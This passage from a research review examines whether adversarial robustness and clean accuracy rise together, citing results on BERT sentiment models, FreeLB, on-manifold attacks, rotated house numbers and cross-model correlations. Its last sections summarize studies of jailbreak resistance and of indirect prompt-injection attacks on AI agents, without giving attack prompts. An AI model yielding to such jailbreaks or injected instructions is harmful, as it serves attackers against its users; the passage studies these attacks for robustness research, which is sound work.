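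The direction of the perturbation seems to matter least where many different changes to training fix the same problem. Better optimizer settings, a limit on the size of updates and random noise have each recovered much of the adversarial gain on GLUE. In instruction tuning, the problem may simply be that the model's answers are too short, which a developer can fix by training on longer ones.

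## Do gains in accuracy and robustness go together?

If robustness raises clean accuracy, the two should rise together. They did in the bird-sound study by Heinrich and colleagues. In text experiments, however, one model became more accurate but easier to fool, and others became much harder to fool with no gain in accuracy.

### Film reviews under attack

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They used two datasets, IMDB and the smaller MR (Movie Reviews), and compared ordinary fine-tuning with seven alternatives:

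- Two methods perturbed the embeddings. One trained on PGD perturbations together with the original text, and the other penalized changes in the model's prediction, as virtual adversarial training does.
- Three methods, called A2T, A2T-MLM and BERT-Attack, replaced words with similar ones that mislead the model and trained on the altered text.
- Two methods rewrote the training reviews without an adversary. Back-translation turns a review into another language and back again, while masked rewriting hides some words and lets a language model fill them in.

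They then attacked each model with four programs that swap words in a review until the prediction changes. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that work, so lower is better. The table shows this rate averaged over the four programs.

| Training | IMDB accuracy | IMDB attack success | MR accuracy | MR attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 63.8% | 85.27% | 62.0% |
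| Embeddings, PGD | 93.80% | 66.2% | 86.59% | 60.5% |
| Embeddings, prediction penalty | 93.24% | 71.4% | 86.49% | 61.5% |
| Words, A2T | 92.59% | 59.5% | 83.58% | 56.1% |
| Words, A2T-MLM | 92.70% | 49.2% | 83.90% | 57.2% |
| Words, BERT-Attack | 92.63% | 52.6% | 84.61% | 56.1% |
| Back-translation | 93.44% | 41.6% | 84.96% | 56.5% |
| Masked rewriting | 93.49% | 61.0% | 85.24% | 60.3% |

PGD on the embeddings gave the best accuracy on both datasets, but on IMDB it also made the attacks succeed more often. The accuracy gain on IMDB is only 0.31 points, and the paper doesn't report how much repeated runs varied. Still, PGD also raised accuracy on Yelp business reviews, which neither model had seen in training, from 91.24% to 92.11% for the model trained on IMDB and from 87.06% to 88.16% for the one trained on MR.

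The averages hide large differences between the attacks:

| Attack | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, PGD | MR, ordinary | MR, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80.6% | 94.7% | 82.1% | 87.8% |
| PSO | 46.4% | 66.2% | 79.8% | 80.7% |
| BAE | 68.8% | 61.0% | 52.1% | 52.9% |
| A2T | 59.5% | 43.0% | 33.8% | 20.9% |

On MR, the PGD model did worse than the ordinary one against three of the four attacks, and its lower average comes entirely from A2T. A2T picks the word to replace using the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, the same gradient that PGD training uses to perturb them. TextFooler instead deletes each word in turn to see which one matters most. PGD training may therefore have made the gradient a less reliable guide for attacks without making the model harder to fool in general.

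Training on substituted words, by contrast, lowered the average attack success rate on both datasets but also lowered accuracy, by up to 0.9 points on IMDB and 1.7 on MR. The models trained on MR lost three to seven points on Yelp. Altinisik and colleagues suspected that some substitutions change a review's meaning but not its label, so the model learns from wrong labels.

Back-translation cut attack success on IMDB by 22 points, more than any other method, but accuracy barely changed. This result is harder to reconcile with the robustness explanation, because if resistance to word swaps improved accuracy, this model should have gained the most.

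However, the PGD perturbations had an L2 length of at most 0.003, and swapping a word probably moves its embedding much further than that. The PGD model could have become more robust to tiny changes in its embeddings while staying vulnerable to word swaps. Altinisik and colleagues did not test this, and instead looked for the source of the accuracy gain in individual neurons, using BERT models fine-tuned to label parts of speech. After PGD training, the neurons most associated with adjectives responded more selectively to them, with 6 matches among 10 words compared with 2 among 15. But the neurons for past-tense verbs went from 5 matches out of 5 to none, so this is weak evidence for a general mechanism.

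### Loss near FreeLB's development examples

Zhu and colleagues did measure robustness in the embedding space. They compared RoBERTa-large models fine-tuned ordinarily, with PGD and with FreeLB. For each development example with embeddings X and label y, they looked for the largest increase in loss within a small distance:

largest increase = maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, X + δ, y) − L(θ, X, y)

They searched with 2,000 steps of PGD. For each example, the budget ε started slightly above the training budget and shrank until the FreeLB model classified the example correctly under attack. Because this favours FreeLB, they repeated the test with budgets that suited the PGD model, and FreeLB still had the smallest increases in loss. The losses below are medians, in ten-thousandths. The scores are from the same models, so they differ slightly from the medians over five seeds in FreeLB's main results.

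| Task and training | Score | Clean loss | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, ordinary | 86.69 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| RTE, PGD | 87.41 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| RTE, FreeLB | 89.21 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| CoLA, ordinary | 69.91 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| CoLA, PGD | 70.84 | 436.1 | 128.2 |
| CoLA, FreeLB | 71.40 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| MRPC, ordinary | 91.67 | 19 | 102 |
| MRPC, PGD | 91.17 | 54 | 57 |
| MRPC, FreeLB | 91.17 | 27 | 36 |

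Zhu and colleagues considered these results consistent with a link between robustness and accuracy. The RTE results fit this link, since the more stable models also scored higher. But on CoLA, the PGD model scored higher than the ordinary model even though its loss rose 21 times as much. On MRPC, both adversarially trained models were much more stable than the ordinary one but scored half a point lower, a difference of about two answers.

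The CoLA result is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because the loss also depends on confidence. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the right label's score minus the wrong label's. At the ordinary model's median values, the margin starts at 7.6 and falls by about 0.8 under attack. At the PGD model's median values, it starts at 3.1 and falls by only 0.3. By this measure the PGD model is more stable, and its loss rises more because it was less confident to begin with. The calculation is rough, since the two medians need not come from the same example. The MRPC result still holds under the same conversion, with the margin falling by about 1.9 for the ordinary model, 0.7 for the PGD model and 0.8 for the FreeLB model.

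Two features of the test limit what it can show about accuracy. Zhu and colleagues used only examples that all three models classified correctly, so the test left out every example that made the models' scores differ. The increases also varied enormously. For the ordinary model on RTE, the median was 5.1 and the standard deviation was 15,087. A few examples were therefore extremely fragile, but they barely affect the median.

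### Changes that stay within realistic data

The best case for a link comes from a narrower kind of robustness, which covers only changes that keep an image on the data manifold. This manifold is the small part of the space of all possible pixel values that real images occupy. A handwritten letter stays on the manifold if it is made bolder or more slanted, but not if grey specks are scattered over its background.

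A classifier can become more robust without improving its clean accuracy. Suppose the sign of a stroke feature u gives the label, and a background pixel v is 0 in every real image. A classifier that uses the sign of u + 10v gets every real image right. If u is 0.5, an attacker who lowers v by 0.1 changes the score from 0.5 to −0.5 and flips the answer. Removing v from the classifier stops this attack but can't improve clean accuracy, because v never varies in real images.

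Now suppose the classifier ignores v but puts its boundary at u = 0.2 instead of 0. An attacker can make it misclassify an image by lowering u from 0.3 to 0.1. The classifier also misclassifies every real image with a u of 0.1, so moving the boundary to 0 improves both robustness and accuracy.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this idea on images. They needed a dataset with a known manifold, so they made one from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which they shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts. For real datasets, including handwritten digits (EMNIST) and clothing (FashionMNIST), they trained a generative network for each class to approximate the manifold. An encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder turns such a list back into an image. Their attack changes z instead of the pixels:

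maximize over ‖ζ‖ ≤ η: L(θ, decoder(z + ζ), y)

The result is still a plausible character or garment, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. Ordinary PGD examples moved off the manifold in a direction almost perpendicular to it. For the artificial letters, the realistic image closest to an attacked image was nearly always the original.

Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. Larger training sets lowered both the test error and the success rate of attacks that stayed on the manifold. They counted only attacks on images the network had classified correctly, so existing errors did not directly affect the success rate. They argue that the two rates fell together because an adversarial example on the manifold is an error on an input that could have been in the test set. The success rate of ordinary pixel attacks hardly changed with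 test error, except in adversarially trained networks.

Training on realistic adversarial examples lowered test error, especially when there were few images. The gain was large for the artificial letters, smaller for EMNIST and slight for FashionMNIST, where the generative network was a poorer approximation. On both real datasets, Stutz and colleagues recovered the gain by training against the worst shift, shear, scaling and rotation of each image, which worked better than random transformations of the same kinds. Ordinary adversarial training needed roughly one and a half to two times as many artificial letters to match the accuracy of standard training. Stutz and colleagues argued that it makes the network learn noise-like patterns as well as the task, although on a simple dataset this might limit overfitting.

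Stutz and colleagues also objected to the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues. In the theorem's constructed task, the attacker makes the weak features look like those of the opposite class. Given the data distribution, the altered input most probably belongs to that opposite class, so they would not call it an adversarial example. The theorem remains correct for an attacker allowed changes of that size, but it doesn't rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust to changes that preserve the most probable label.

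This supports a version of the robustness explanation, but one that is almost true by definition. Robustness to realistic changes improves accuracy because the test set contains such changes. Goodfellow and colleagues, however, got their gain by shifting each pixel by up to a quarter of its range, which produces digits that do not resemble those in the test set.

### Rotated house numbers

Photographs of house numbers are often tilted, so a rotated one is still realistic. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, trained networks on SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 against rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. They drew ten random transformations of each image and trained on the worst. Some versions of the method added a penalty on the squared distance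 between the network's outputs for the original and transformed image. A test image counted as robustly classified only if the network classified all 775 rotated and shifted versions correctly. The results are averages over five runs.

| Training | SVHN, clean | SVHN, worst case | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.48% | 18.85% | 92.11% | 9.52% |
| Random transformation | 93.97% | 82.60% | 89.93% | 58.29% |
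| Random, with penalty | 96.09% | 90.48% | 88.75% | 71.49% |
| Worst of ten | 96.03% | 90.35% | 91.76% | 71.17% |
| Worst of ten, with penalty | 96.53% | 92.55% | 90.53% | 77.06% |

On SVHN, training on the worst of ten transformations raised both clean and worst-case accuracy, and the penalty raised both further. Yang and colleagues proved that the two goals coincide under certain conditions. For rotations, images can be grouped into families, each containing the rotated versions of one picture. If every image in a family has the same label, a model can make the same prediction for the whole family without losing accuracy. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the most robust predictor then also has the lowest ordinary loss. If the data also include all the rotated versions, every predictor with the lowest ordinary loss must be robust to them.

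Small pixel changes don't sort images this way, because one altered image can be within the perturbation budget of two originals with different labels. The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues constructed therefore can't arise under this theorem's conditions.

The theorem allows the two kinds of accuracy to rise together, but in the table they do not always do so. Random transformations without a penalty raised worst-case accuracy on SVHN by 64 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5. On CIFAR-10, every method made the network far more robust and slightly less accurate. Objects in those photographs are mostly upright, so strongly rotated ones are less likely to appear in the test set. Raghunathan and colleagues had found a small gain on CIFAR-10 with similar training, so whether such training raises or lowers accuracy there probably depends on details of the setup.

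Using the worst transformation did not always give the best clean accuracy either. In another pair of SVHN runs, Yang and colleagues kept the penalty but computed the classification loss on the original images. Clean accuracy was 96.34% with random transformations and 96.05% with the worst of ten, although the network trained with the worst of ten was more robust (92.16% against 90.51%). All these differences are small, and the researchers set the strength of the penalty using worst-case accuracy on the test set. Still, the results suggest that much of the gain on SVHN came from requiring consistent answers, whether the transformations were random or adversarial.

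### Robustness and capability across models

A different kind of evidence comes from comparing many finished models. Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that summarizes its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They then ranked the models by this score and by several robustness tests, and compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are reversed. For image models, they used ImageNet accuracy to measure capability.

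| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI (sentences people wrote to fool older models) | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE (GLUE questions with typos, swapped words and other changes) | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ (stronger word changes) | 0.46 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model | −0.43 |
| Jailbreaks found with gradients | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A (unaltered photographs that are hard to classify) | 0.98 |
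| PGD on ImageNet | −0.42 |

On some tests, then, robustness looks like a by-product of capability, while on others more capable models seem slightly less robust. The pattern for images matches the distinction Stutz and colleagues drew. ImageNet-A contains real photographs, so doing well on it is a form of ordinary generalization, whereas PGD produces images that no camera would take. The AdvGLUE result has a simpler explanation, which is that scores on the original GLUE questions had a correlation of 0.62 with capability, so the altered questions mostly measured whether a model could do the tasks at all.

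The negative correlation for PGD mostly reflects the accuracy that ImageNet models are known to lose when trained with large budgets. More than fifty of the image models were versions of four ResNet architectures, which Salman and colleagues had trained with budgets from almost nothing to very large. As the budget grows, these networks become more robust and less accurate, which by itself produces a negative correlation. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether more accurate image models are harder to attack.

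Tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests, measure something different. A model passes by refusing, but it could also pass by being too weak to produce a harmful answer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later study of models released in 2024 and 2025, found almost no relation between jailbreak resistance and a combined score on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge. The correlation was 0.08 across 21 models, compared with 0.60 between the same knowledge score and success at customer-service tasks. In an expanded comparison of 41 models, the correlation between the knowledge score and jailbreak resistance was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60. The difference between 0.08 and 0.34 could be due to chance.

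Correlations measured on only a few models can easily be misleading. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, He and Zharmagambetov (2026) report that capability and robustness were only weakly correlated in a public competition to attack AI agents, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and highly vulnerable.

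None of these comparisons isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the models also differ in size, data and refusal training. They do show that developers can't expect a more capable model to be more resistant to jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed greatly in their resistance depending on which company had made them. Among models from the same company, the correlation between knowledge and resistance averaged 0.26, but it was positive for some companies and negative for others.
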